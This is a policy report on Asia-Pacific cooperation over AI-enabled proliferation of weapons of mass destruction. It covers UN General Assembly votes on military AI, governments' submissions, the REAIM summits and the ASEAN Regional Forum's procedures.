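# Regional security cooperation on AI-enabled proliferation risks in the Asia-Pacific

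## What AI-enabled proliferation is, and who could restrain it in the Asia-Pacific

AI-enabled proliferation is the spread of weapons of mass destruction (WMD), or of the means to make or pay for them, with the help of artificial intelligence. WMD are nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and governments have tried since the 1960s to limit who holds them. Their treaties, inspections and export controls mostly track physical things such as uranium, chemicals and missile parts, but AI is largely software and know-how, which can cross a border without going through customs.

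The Asia-Pacific has a large stake in the problem. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, are both active in the region. The region also has several leading AI developers and most of the world's advanced chip factories. Its governments often discuss AI and weapons, but they have no verifiable agreement to exercise restraint.

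### Four different risks

Official texts tend to combine several dangers in one sentence. In September 2024, a REAIM summit on military AI in Seoul produced a "Blueprint for Action". AFP reported in *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) that the Blueprint is not legally binding and that China did not sign it. A single paragraph of the Blueprint (REAIM, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*) covers both the need to stop AI from contributing to WMD proliferation and the need for humans to control decisions on nuclear use. These two issues involve different people doing different things, and at least two other risks are distinct from both.

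The most direct danger is that AI helps someone make a weapon. A small group with little laboratory training could ask a general-purpose chatbot questions that once required an experienced chemist. The danger depends on uplift, meaning how much the model improves the group's chances compared with a search engine or a textbook, and researchers' measurements of it are mixed. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the European Commission already lists lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons among the "systemic risks" of the most advanced models. A voluntary EU code directs developers of such models to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by default. Most major AI companies had signed the code by January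 2026, but Meta had refused and no Chinese company had endorsed it.

AI can also help a weapons programme indirectly, by raising money or hiding purchases. The usual example is North Korea, whose IT workers use AI to write job applications and pass interviews under false names, then send their wages from foreign employers home to a state under sanctions. A smuggler might use the same tools to forge paperwork that hides where a sensitive machine is going. The people best placed to stop this are employers, bank staff and customs officers, few of whom see their work as arms control.

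AI weapons can themselves proliferate. An armed group might obtain drones that, once switched on, find and attack targets with no further human decision. At United Nations consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended, many participants welcomed the chance to discuss how such weapons could reach non-state groups, according to Bruun and colleagues. This is proliferation in a looser sense than the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons do not cover it.

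Powerful AI models also spread, by theft or by deliberate release. A company that runs a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Some developers instead publish their models' parameters, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter such an open-weight model, and can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Publication lets researchers inspect a model and lets poorer countries use one without depending on a foreign company. But nobody can recall the copies, so any restraint has to come before release, in the country where the developer works, even though the consequences may occur anywhere.

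The danger of AI in nuclear command systems is that a crisis escalates into nuclear war, whereas the other risks involve a new state or group gaining a weapon. For example, warning software could label a missile exercise as an attack, leaving officers a few minutes to doubt it. It is hard to tell how far states have adopted AI in these systems, because all nine nuclear-armed states keep them secret. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, assume that AI mainly does support jobs such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, and that it has little part in targeting, advice to leaders in a crisis or the authority to launch. Diplomacy on this issue has concentrated on human control, the principle that people, not machines, decide on the use of force. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) traces this focus through a 2022 working paper in which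 France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed themselves to human control of nuclear decisions. In 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged every nuclear-armed state to agree to the same.

Escalation and proliferation overlap slightly. A government that fears a rival's AI could find its missiles may respond by building more of them. Specialists call this vertical proliferation, meaning growth or improvement in the arsenals of states that already have nuclear weapons. But a promise to keep humans in charge of a launch addresses escalation and does nothing about the chatbot or the false job applicant. Support for human control is therefore not a policy on AI and proliferation, even when a government presents it as one.

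### Restraint, and how anyone would know

Restraint here means a state's commitment not to build, use, release or transfer something that it could. A government might promise, for example, not to let AI authorise a nuclear launch or not to allow the export of a certain kind of model. Such promises mean little unless the other parties can verify that the state keeps them. Verification in nuclear arms control has relied on inspectors, satellites, seals and formal declarations of what each side holds. But New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, which ended a source of official data on both countries' deployments. Kristensen and Korda add that nuclear-armed states in general are becoming less open about their arsenals. Verification of AI has barely begun by comparison, because models are easy to copy and hide.

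States that will not accept limits may still agree to a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers suspicion without restricting weapons, such as notifying neighbours of a missile test. The chair's statement of the ASEAN Regional Forum (2026) describes the Annual Security Outlook, a publication meant to make participants' views of regional security more transparent, as one such measure. Nobody checks what participants write in it, so a participant can conceal a programme and still take part in good standing.

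Diplomats sort talks into tracks. Track 1 means official talks between governments, the only kind that can commit a state to anything. Track 2 means unofficial talks between academics, retired officers and other experts, who can raise ideas that serving ministers cannot yet put forward. The best-known Asian example is the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, a non-governmental body founded in 1993. It has member committees in nearly every country of the region, according to Pacific Forum's *The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP)*. Track 1.5 brings officials and experts together, with the officials usually speaking in a personal capacity.

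### The rules, and who has accepted them

Four sets of rules matter most.

- Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) promise not to help others get the bomb and to pursue disarmament, while all other members promise not to acquire it and accept international inspection of their nuclear material.
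- Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, but they have no inspectorate.
- Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 give up chemical weapons, destroy any they have and admit international inspectors.
- Security Council Resolution 1540, of 2004, obliges every UN member to deny support to non-state actors who seek WMD, to outlaw their attempts, and to control sensitive materials at home and at the border.

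Resolution 1540 comes closest to covering a small group with a chatbot, because it deals with non-state actors and binds even countries that have joined none of the treaties. But it predates modern AI, and its controls cover only technology named in a relevant treaty, multilateral arrangement or national control list, so a published AI model falls outside them until a government or group of governments lists it.

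The NPT is under strain. In May 2026, its members failed for the third review conference in a row to agree on a final document. Vietnam's UN ambassador, Do Hung Viet, who presided, put much of the blame on a sentence about Iran, according to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference also did not discuss the link between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

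The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose eleven members decide by consensus, leads three official forums that bring the region's governments together. The ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) is the broadest. Its May 2026 directory lists 27 participants, and the United Kingdom became the 28th in July. ASEAN's *EAS Participating Countries* lists 19 countries in the East Asia Summit. The ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting-Plus (ADMM-Plus) has met since 2010 and consists of ASEAN and eight partners (ASEAN, 2026). The summit and the defence ministers' meeting have the same 19 member countries, so they share a column below.

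The warhead numbers are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. Their overview has no separate figure for the United States, but they estimate that it and Russia together hold about 83 per cent of the world's 9,745 usable warheads. Subtracting Russia's warheads leaves roughly 3,700 for the United States.

| State | Usable warheads | NPT | ARF | East Asia Summit and ADMM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
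| United States | about 3,700 | Member, recognised nuclear power | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | about 4,400 | Member, recognised nuclear power | Yes | Yes |
| China | about 620 | Member, recognised nuclear power | Yes | Yes |
| India | about 190 | Never joined | Yes | Yes |
| Pakistan | about 170 | Never joined | Yes | No |
| North Korea | about 60 | Announced withdrawal in 2003; status disputed | Yes | No |
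| Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand | None | Members | Yes | Yes |
| ASEAN's eleven members | None | Members | Yes | Yes |

Only the ARF includes all six of these nuclear-armed states. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, belongs to none of the three forums. Treaty coverage is more complete for the other weapons, since India and Pakistan belong to both the biological and the chemical weapons conventions. North Korea has joined only the biological one.

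North Korea's status under the NPT depends on how its notice of withdrawal is counted. A state that wants to leave must give three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it on the last day of the three months. When it revived the notice on 10 January 2003, it argued that only one day of the original period remained. CISAC's *NPT Withdrawal* points out that this interpretation left the Security Council one day to react, although the notice period exists to give the Council time. NTI, a non-proliferation research organisation, records the general view that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, but the members have never issued a statement saying so. According to Arms Control Association's *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats*, the treaty's depositaries, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, could not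 agree on how to treat North Korea's status at a treaty meeting that spring, and the other members were also split.

The ambiguity remains more than twenty years after the meeting. If North Korea is still a member of the treaty, its arsenal is a continuing breach, but if it left, it is bound mainly by Security Council resolutions. North Korea's own position is clear. In May 2026 its UN envoy, Kim Song, objected to the United States and others questioning the country's status as a nuclear-armed state, as CP24 reported in *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026).

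### Why Asia has nothing like Europe's arms control bodies

The Asia-Pacific has never had a region-wide system of military agreements like the one Europe built during and after the Cold War. European states, the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union (later Russia) negotiated most of those agreements through the process that became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Governments exchanged yearly data on their forces, announced large exercises in advance and let foreign inspectors watch. A 1990 treaty capped tanks, artillery and combat aircraft across the continent. For about two decades, European officers could count one another's tanks on arranged visits. Much of this system has since broken down, and Russia left the 1990 treaty in 2023.

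ASEAN's habit of consensus, which people often blame, can't be the whole explanation, because the OSCE also decides by consensus. Still, under the same ASEAN Regional Forum statement of July 2026, any change to the forum must follow the principles of "consensus and consultation", which lets a single reluctant government stop a proposal.

The structure of the region's rivalries probably explains more. Cold War Europe had two blocs of roughly comparable strength, so negotiators could set one ceiling for each, whereas Asia's rivalries form a chain. Kristensen and Korda observe that India's nuclear planning now puts more emphasis on longer-range weapons that seem directed at China, though the rivalry with Pakistan still shapes it heavily. China measures itself against the United States, whose stockpile is about six times as large, and Chinese officials have long argued that the biggest arsenals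 should shrink first. A limit that reassured India and Pakistan about each other might leave India feeling exposed to China. Washington's alliances in Asia are also mostly separate treaties with single countries, so the region has no counterpart to NATO that could bargain for one side.

Borders are the other large difference. The European process began in 1975 with a political declaration that accepted existing frontiers. In Asia, the status of Taiwan, the division of Korea, Kashmir and the South China Sea all remain in dispute, and a treaty that counts forces by territory has to specify whose territory it is. Some disputes are violent, and three of the six armed conflicts between states that SIPRI (2026) counted worldwide in 2025 were between Asian neighbours: India and Pakistan, Cambodia and Thailand, and Afghanistan and Pakistan. Cambodia and Thailand are both members of ASEAN. India's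 strikes in May 2025 hit Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles.

Hostile states can still agree to restraint. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. But such agreements are bilateral and narrow, and this one covers fixed facilities.

The UN maintains a disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific (UNRCPD), whose work on AI consists of briefings and training. Before the General Assembly's disarmament committee met in October 2025, the centre helped organise two sessions for the region's diplomats on military AI and digital security, according to its *Regional Briefings on Information and Communications Technologies and Artificial Intelligence*. On military AI, the sessions covered relevant General Assembly resolutions and state-led initiatives, to give delegates some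 background for the committee's debates.

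## How the region's governments have voted and argued on military AI

The UN General Assembly first voted on military AI on 24 December 2024, when it adopted Resolution 79/239, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, encouraged states to address the risks, and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, but nearly every state votes on them and the UN publishes each state's vote, so they are a good record of what each government will support in public.

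The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) records 159 votes in favour, two against and five abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against. China, the United States, India, Pakistan, Japan, South Korea, Australia and all eleven current ASEAN members voted in favour. Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, and none of them belongs to the ASEAN Regional Forum.

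Proliferation was a minor theme in the draft, which came out of the First Committee, where the Assembly handles disarmament. The United Nations reported after the committee's vote that the draft listed risks including arms races, miscalculation and escalation, and ended the list with "proliferation to non-State actors". The phrase seems to use "proliferation" in the looser sense, to mean military AI reaching armed groups.

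A year later the sponsors introduced Resolution 80/58. More states voted for it, but more also voted against it because the United States changed sides. The 2025 counts below come from Bruun and colleagues, who also list Australia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore among the resolution's co-sponsors.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | ARF participants against | ARF participants abstaining |
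|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239, military AI (December 2024) | 159 | 2 | 5 | North Korea, Russia | None |
| 80/58, military AI (December 2025) | 167 | 5 | 5 | North Korea, Russia, United States | None |
| 80/57, autonomous weapons (December 2025) | 164 | 6 | 7 | North Korea, Russia, United States | China |

In practice, resolution 80/58 led to an "informal exchange" between governments, companies and campaigners in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls it the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. Governments could vote for the meeting without giving anything up, so the 167 votes in favour are weak evidence of support for restraint. The five votes against are more informative because those governments objected even to a meeting.

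### The vote on AI in nuclear command

On 6 November 2025, the First Committee also approved a more demanding text on AI in the systems that leaders use to control nuclear weapons. *Understanding the UN's Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (fundsforNGOs, 2025) lists the sponsors as Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, and gives the committee's vote as 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026) gives 118 to 9, also with 44 abstentions, which is probably the later vote in the full Assembly.

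In the first paragraph of the resolution, the states in favour demand that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. Russia and the United States opposed both this resolution and the general one on military AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

The United States can hardly have voted as it did because it opposed human control of nuclear decisions. It had committed itself to that principle in 2022, with Britain and France, and affirmed it jointly with China in 2024. A nuclear-armed government may be willing to make such a promise on its own terms and still refuse to have it demanded by a General Assembly made up mostly of non-nuclear states. That would also help to explain why 44 states abstained on this resolution when only five did on 80/58. In any case,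 the resolution deals with escalation and not with proliferation.

### Why governments refused or abstained

Governments that withheld their votes had different and sometimes opposite reasons. Several explained their reasons in the views that Secretary-General Guterres collected and published in June 2025 in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025).

Russia opened its contribution by welcoming the adoption of Resolution 79/239, which it had voted against less than four months earlier. But it sees "no convincing grounds" for new restrictions on AI weapons, and considers even voluntary norms for "responsible" use premature. It argues that Western countries promote the idea of responsible use, that international law does not recognise the criteria behind it, and that many states have not agreed to it. It also opposes creating new forums because it considers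 the existing ones sufficient.

Iran, which abstained on both military AI resolutions, also dislikes the word "responsible" and wants to replace it with "peaceful". Iran and Russia declined to support Resolution 79/239 for different reasons. Russia accepts that existing law applies fully to AI weapons, but considers that law sufficient and wants no more rules. Iran thinks it too early to assert that existing law fully applies, which is the resolution's central claim, and would prefer new, legally binding arrangements.

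China voted for the 2024 resolution but abstained in December 2025 on a resolution on autonomous weapons that urged negotiators to finish the elements of a future agreement. The abstention is probably related to a dispute in the Geneva talks. According to Bruun and colleagues, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion, while most states wanted to remove it so that any rules would also cover systems that injure people or damage property. A state that wants the narrower description has reason to be wary of a resolution that pushes for an agreement.

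Bruun and colleagues offer several likely causes for the American reversal: the change of administration, worsening relations between the major powers, and objections to specific wording. They discuss the autonomous weapons resolution, but the United States made the same switch on resolution 80/58 on the same day. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, also found the new administration's politics reflected in the voting results.

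North Korea voted against all three resolutions in the table and sent Guterres no views. But in November 2026 it co-sponsored a Russian draft on AI governance with Belarus, Burkina Faso and Nicaragua, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. The Assembly's economic committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN count cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft excluded military uses. Pyongyang was thus willing to endorse rules for AI in development, including a clause on human rights, as long as they did not cover its armed forces.

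### What they say about proliferation

Thirty-one governments sent views in time for Guterres's report. They include China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea, Russia and Singapore. Australia (2025) submitted its views in August, after the deadline. The United States, the Philippines and North Korea are not in the collection.

South Korea is the most explicit about weapons of mass destruction (WMD). It warns that "irresponsible actors" could use AI to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, and it wants strong controls to keep potentially harmful military AI away from them. Japan also calls on states to prevent AI from contributing to WMD proliferation, whether by governments or others. Both positions closely follow the Seoul Blueprint's paragraph on WMD. South Korea hosted a summit to produce that document.

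Other governments mean something different by proliferation. Pakistan worries that autonomous weapons will spread easily, start arms races and reach non-state groups. Indonesia lists the spread of military AI to such groups among a dozen other risks. Russia lists nine ways to reduce risk, the last of which is keeping AI weapons from non-state actors. China says countries should "reduce proliferation risks" but doesn't name a weapon or a recipient, and it adds in the same sentence that this must not hinder innovation or peaceful uses. India does not include proliferation among its points for regulating military AI. Singapore discusses malicious actors, but as people who might attack or manipulate an AI system, and it proposes better engineering as the remedy.

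Australia is the only country in these submissions to propose a specific tool, and a customs service could act on it. It encourages states to support the existing export control groups and to share information and case studies, so that countries can control technologies missing from today's lists. This addresses the gap in Resolution 1540, under which a published AI model is not controlled until someone lists it. The proposal is modest because it leaves each government to decide what to list.

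It also faces the main objection from developing countries. India insists that nobody should restrict access to technology for development. Indonesia accepts that proliferation is a risk but rejects conditions or barriers that would keep poorer states from using AI. Pakistan asks for "non-discriminatory" access to peaceful uses, and China has raised a similar complaint in a separate Assembly resolution. Their concern has some merit. A control that kept a dangerous tool from an armed group could also keep it from a university in Jakarta, and the governments that run the export control groups are mostly rich and mostly allied with the United States.

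The UN's division of work on AI creates a further difficulty. Resolution 79/239 concerns AI "in the military domain", but a small group that asks a commercial chatbot about chemistry has no military and is not using a military system. The UN handles civilian AI separately, through a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but Bruun and colleagues point out that states restricted both bodies to non-military matters. The most direct form of AI-enabled proliferation therefore fits neither track well, because it uses civilian software to produce a weapon.

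Guterres tried to bridge this gap. In the report on military AI, he wrote that AI can lower the barrier to developing or acquiring chemical and biological weapons for both states and non-state actors, and he urged governments to assess how that affects existing treaties. A month later, he went further in the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology* (2025), warning that AI tools for biological design could help people get around export controls. Both passages were his own assessments and did not commit any government to act.

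India's preferred approach, which is to regulate the applications and use of AI but not the technology or its components, would make the gap harder to close. The approach is sensible for many military purposes, since the same image-recognition software can guide a rescue or an attack. But a general-purpose model has no single application, and governments that can regulate only how people use it cannot act before its developer publishes it.

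### The dispute over binding rules

Pakistan and the Philippines have gone furthest in seeking binding law. Pakistan wants a legally binding protocol against autonomous weapons that operate without human control or cannot comply with the laws of war. In 2023, the Philippines and thirteen other states proposed a full draft of such a protocol. Indonesia calls for "legal and regulatory" frameworks on military AI in general, though it does not say these must be treaties.

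South Korea, by contrast, considers binding instruments premature until states share an understanding of what responsible military AI is, and it warns that too much caution could stifle useful technology. Japan and Australia want "flexible, balanced and realistic" governance and favor voluntary declarations. China asks for clear guidelines and for frameworks based on universal participation and broad consensus, but it does not request a treaty. India supports "appropriate" regulation that respects national jurisdiction. Singapore has not stated a preference on legal form and would accept a UN working group open to all states.

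Much of the argument is about where to discuss military AI, because a forum's rules determine whether a single government can block a decision. The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus. Russia considers this the best place to discuss military AI and opposes moving the subject elsewhere. In the General Assembly, a majority can adopt a text over any government's objection, and both military AI resolutions passed this way.

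Pakistan wants to spread the work across several UN bodies and give the nuclear part to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where it proposed a new agenda item in 2023. Under its plan, states would negotiate a commitment to human judgment in nuclear decisions, a ban on using AI to attack or deceive nuclear command systems, and limits on AI that could set off a pre-emptive strike. These measures would be real restraints and are more precise than anything else in the region's submissions, but the Conference is unlikely to agree to them. It works by consensus, last completed a treaty in 1996, and has for years failed to open talks on a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs, largely because Pakistan objects.

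The plan reflects Pakistan's interests. It warns that AI-assisted surveillance could give a state false confidence that it can destroy an opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike, and that automated conventional weapons could cause escalation in regions with nuclear arms. It names no country, but these warnings fit Pakistan's position beside a larger and richer neighbour. China and Russia do not mention nuclear weapons in their submissions.

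Governments are far from agreeing even on narrower rules for autonomous weapons. In September 2025, 42 members of the 1981 treaty said they were ready to move towards negotiating a new instrument. Pakistan was the only one of the twelve governments compared here to join them. India, Japan and Singapore were arguing for a definition that covers only weapons able to identify, select and engage a target by themselves, because they fear that a looser one would include ordinary guided missiles. Any future limit on transfers would follow the definition, so a narrow one would exclude more of the drones that armed groups could obtain.

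Support in the UN General Assembly has stayed high. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee vote, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A month later, the Geneva talks ended with an agreement to hold more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia had weakened the text and left open whether any future measures would be binding.

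### Who accepts verification

None of the nine submissions from the region's main governments includes an offer to let another state check the government's military AI. The word "verification" appears, but it often refers to technical testing. When South Korea recommends "verification, validation and accreditation", it means that an army should test its own software before relying on it. China's "testing and assessment system" appears to be similar, and neither process would let a neighbouring state check whether the army had kept a promise.

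South Korea is interested in using AI to help verify compliance with existing treaties, though this would not involve examining military AI itself. It suggests that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, could use AI to sort data and find anomalies, and that similar tools could detect early signs of chemical or biological weapons use and uncover sanctions evasion. These uses are of practical importance to South Korea because it borders North Korea.

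Most of the region's governments describe their own rules for military AI. Japan's defence ministry published a policy in July 2024 that names seven priority fields for its use of AI, including target detection and command and control. Singapore has had four principles for military AI since 2021. India is developing a framework for judging whether defence AI is trustworthy. Australia subjects new weapons to legal review and wants other states to do the same. Russia is willing to exchange information on how states apply a set of guiding principles from 2019, but it insists that each state choose its own methods of human control, and it rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" as having no legal basis. Indonesia favours the phrase but concedes that there is no agreement on what it requires in practice.

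Pakistan comes closest to proposing a common record of military AI capabilities. It suggests that the UN secretary-general keep a catalogue, and that states might later negotiate a UN register. Governments would supply the information voluntarily, as a confidence-building measure. As is usual with such measures, a state could leave out whatever it most wanted to hide.

The table compares what each government has said or done in the UN and at the REAIM summits. A blank record on a point does not mean the government opposes it.

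| Government | Binding rules | Proliferation or non-state actors | Verification by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Wants guidelines and consensus-based frameworks; requests no treaty | Mentions "proliferation risks" in general | None offered; proposes testing and assessment |
| United States | Voted against both 2025 resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons | No submission; endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, which covers WMD | No submission |
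| Japan | Prefers voluntary declarations | Yes, WMD spread by states and non-state actors | None offered; supports transparency |
| South Korea | Considers them premature | Yes, including chemical and biological weapons | None for military AI; wants AI to help check other treaties |
| India | Supports "appropriate" regulation under national jurisdiction | Not among its points for regulation | None offered |
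| Pakistan | Yes, for autonomous weapons; wants talks on nuclear restraint | Yes, AI weapons reaching non-state groups | Voluntary catalogue, possibly a register |
| Australia | Prefers voluntary declarations | Yes, with export controls as the remedy | None offered; shares policies and legal reviews |
| Singapore | No stated preference; open to a UN working group | Not as a proliferation risk | None offered |
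| Indonesia | Wants legal and regulatory frameworks | Yes, military AI reaching non-state groups | None offered; supports sharing of policies |
| Philippines | Yes, for autonomous weapons | No submission | No submission |
| Russia | No | Yes, AI weapons reaching non-state groups | None offered; would exchange information |
| North Korea | Voted against all three resolutions; no submission | No submission | No submission |

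### The REAIM summits

Governments that found the UN too slow had already begun to meet elsewhere. The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. It produced a short, voluntary "Call to Action", which both the United States and China endorsed. Later that year the United States launched its own voluntary Political Declaration on military AI, which Australia and Singapore joined.

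South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Officials had prepared for it through regional consultations, including one for Asia in Singapore. More than 90 countries took part, and about 60 endorsed the resulting Blueprint for Action, including the United States, Japan, Australia and Singapore. China, which had accepted the vaguer text in The Hague, did not endorse it.

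China's submission to Guterres seven months later suggests why. Beijing wants the UN to play its "due role" and favours platforms open to all parties. It also says that major powers should not seek absolute military superiority through AI, a demand aimed fairly plainly at the United States. The Blueprint, which American allies had drafted outside the UN, met neither wish. It was also more specific than its predecessor, notably on nuclear weapons, and governments are easier to hold to specific promises. Russia more bluntly calls the summits divisive and says that their documents cannot serve as a basis for further work.

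South Korea kept the process going while the third summit was delayed from September 2025 to February 2026. In September 2025, it used its Security Council seat to hold a high-level debate on AI, where it presented the recommendations of an expert commission that the first summit had set up. The Council neither planned nor took a decision at the debate.

The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain. Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed its declaration, a voluntary list of principles. South Korea signed, but the United States and China did not. Support had fallen by around two-fifths since the Seoul summit, while the UN vote rose from 159 to 167. The two trends are compatible because voting for a three-day discussion requires nothing of a government, whereas signing a list of principles invites questions about its own army. The summits once had one advantage over the UN: the leading military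 AI powers might agree on something in a smaller meeting. Without Washington or Beijing, the process now mainly involves middle powers that were already inclined to restraint.

### Regional measures

Guterres argued that regional organisations are well placed to develop transparency and confidence-building measures for military AI, and encouraged states to design them for local conditions. Indonesia agreed that regional arrangements could help build a global consensus. Singapore pointed to the joint statement on defence AI that ASEAN ministers adopted in February 2025.

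The UN's own contribution in the region has been educational. UNRCPD helped run two identical briefings in September 2025 so that delegates could attend whichever suited them, and it plans further sessions at hours that work for officials in Asian and Pacific capitals as well as diplomats in New York. These sessions meet a real need, as only 31 governments sent Guterres their views on military AI, compared with 73 that had contributed to a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and colleagues infer that many governments have yet to work out a position. Briefings can help a small foreign ministry form one, but they cannot bring rivals closer together.

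South Asia shows how hard regional agreement on arms control is. On 2 November 2026 the First Committee approved a draft from Pakistan and Belarus supporting conventional arms control at the regional and subregional level. The draft did not concern AI. It won the support of 180 states, and only India and Israel voted against it. India cited cross-border security concerns, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026).

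## The ASEAN Regional Forum and its expert study groups

The ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) never votes. Under its 1995 Concept Paper (reprinted in ASEAN Regional Forum, 2024), participants decide by consensus and move "at a pace comfortable to all participants". India could not stop the draft on regional arms control at the UN, but its objection alone would have been enough to block it in the ARF.

The paper set out three stages. Participants would first build confidence in one another, then develop preventive diplomacy (ways to stop disputes from becoming conflicts), and eventually find ways to resolve conflicts. More than thirty years later, confidence-building is still the Forum's main task. ASEAN's drafters expected slow progress because they thought governments that did not trust one another were unlikely to accept mechanisms "perceived to be intrusive and/or autonomous". Any serious check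 on a neighbour's AI would be intrusive, so the drafters' reasoning implies that the Forum would adopt such checks late, if at all.

### How a proposal reaches the ministers

The Forum's 28 participants include the European Union as well as individual states. Their foreign ministers meet once a year, and officials do most of the work in between. Five annual "inter-sessional" meetings cover disaster relief, counter-terrorism and transnational crime, maritime security, non-proliferation and disarmament, and the security of information and communications technology (ICT).

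A government that wanted a workshop on AI and chemical weapons, for example, would write a concept paper and find co-chairs, by custom at least one from ASEAN and one from outside. Officials would discuss the paper at the non-proliferation meeting and again at a support group that monitors all the Forum's work. Senior officials would then endorse it and pass it to the ministers for approval. In 2026 these meetings took place on 13–14 April, 12–13 May, 9 June and 23 July, according to the ASEAN Regional Forum's *List of Track I Activities* (2026). An uncontroversial idea can therefore go from first discussion to approval in about three months, and the workshop would follow in the next year. A government that misses the April meeting probably has to wait for the next one.

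Ministers see a proposal only if it has a full set of co-chairs and every participant consents, as officials confirmed in the ASEAN Regional Forum's *Co-Chairs' Summary Report* (2025) on that year's support group. This gives each government several chances to object, so it seldom has to refuse outright. The ASEAN Regional Forum's *Co-Chairs' Summary Report* (2024) on a non-proliferation meeting in Honolulu records two examples. Japan proposed a workshop with the Philippines and the EU on missile proliferation, and China suggested cutting the concept paper's reference to the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement on ballistic missiles that China has not joined. The Philippines planned an event on a treaty to end production of material for nuclear bombs, and Pakistan called the treaty discriminatory.

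Neither event appears in the Forum's list of activities for the following two years. The list does not include reasons, and money or scheduling may have mattered more than the objections. Domestic politics can also end a proposal, as in 2025, when a workshop on climate change and preventive diplomacy was dropped because the new US administration had changed policy. That spring, the United States proposed two counter-terrorism workshops. The one on reintegrating violent extremists took place in November 2025. The other, on terrorists' use of drones, was more closely related to the spread of AI weapons than anything else on the Forum's programme, but it had not taken place by July 2026.

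### AI at the non-proliferation meetings

The Honolulu meeting, from 29 April to 1 May 2024, is the clearest case in the Forum's published records of officials discussing AI alongside weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The United States, Thailand and Sri Lanka co-chaired it. Ann Ganzer of the US State Department opened by naming AI and biotechnology among the technologies that could transform economies, and said such rapid change made non-proliferation more pressing. Dayani Mendis of Sri Lanka's foreign ministry called for guidelines on lethal autonomous weapons.

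The agenda for the first afternoon included a 105-minute session on emerging technologies. After an introduction, delegates split into three groups, each led by a specialist from an American institution: Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for AI, the National Academies for biotechnology, and the University of California, Berkeley for quantum technology. The groups then met together to share what they had discussed.

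The co-chairs reported that the subjects were new to many delegates, who had a lot of questions. Some asked how the technologies would affect countries at different levels of development, and how governments could reduce the risks of tools that are already widespread. Participants agreed to look for ways to continue the discussion and suggested giving it more time in future. But the co-chairs' account includes no specific danger, such as a chatbot helping an amateur chemist, and no proposed remedy. Their list of follow-up tasks covers concept papers for new activities and the choice of the next co-chairs, but not AI.

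The delegates were better prepared for physical shipments, as an exercise on the second day showed. In the scenario, a ship carrying missile technology to a country under UN sanctions was passing through their port. They asked how reliable the intelligence was, where the cargo came from and whether it might harm the people sent to seize it. Export controls and port inspections exist to answer such questions, but few of these questions help with an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download without going through a port or customs.

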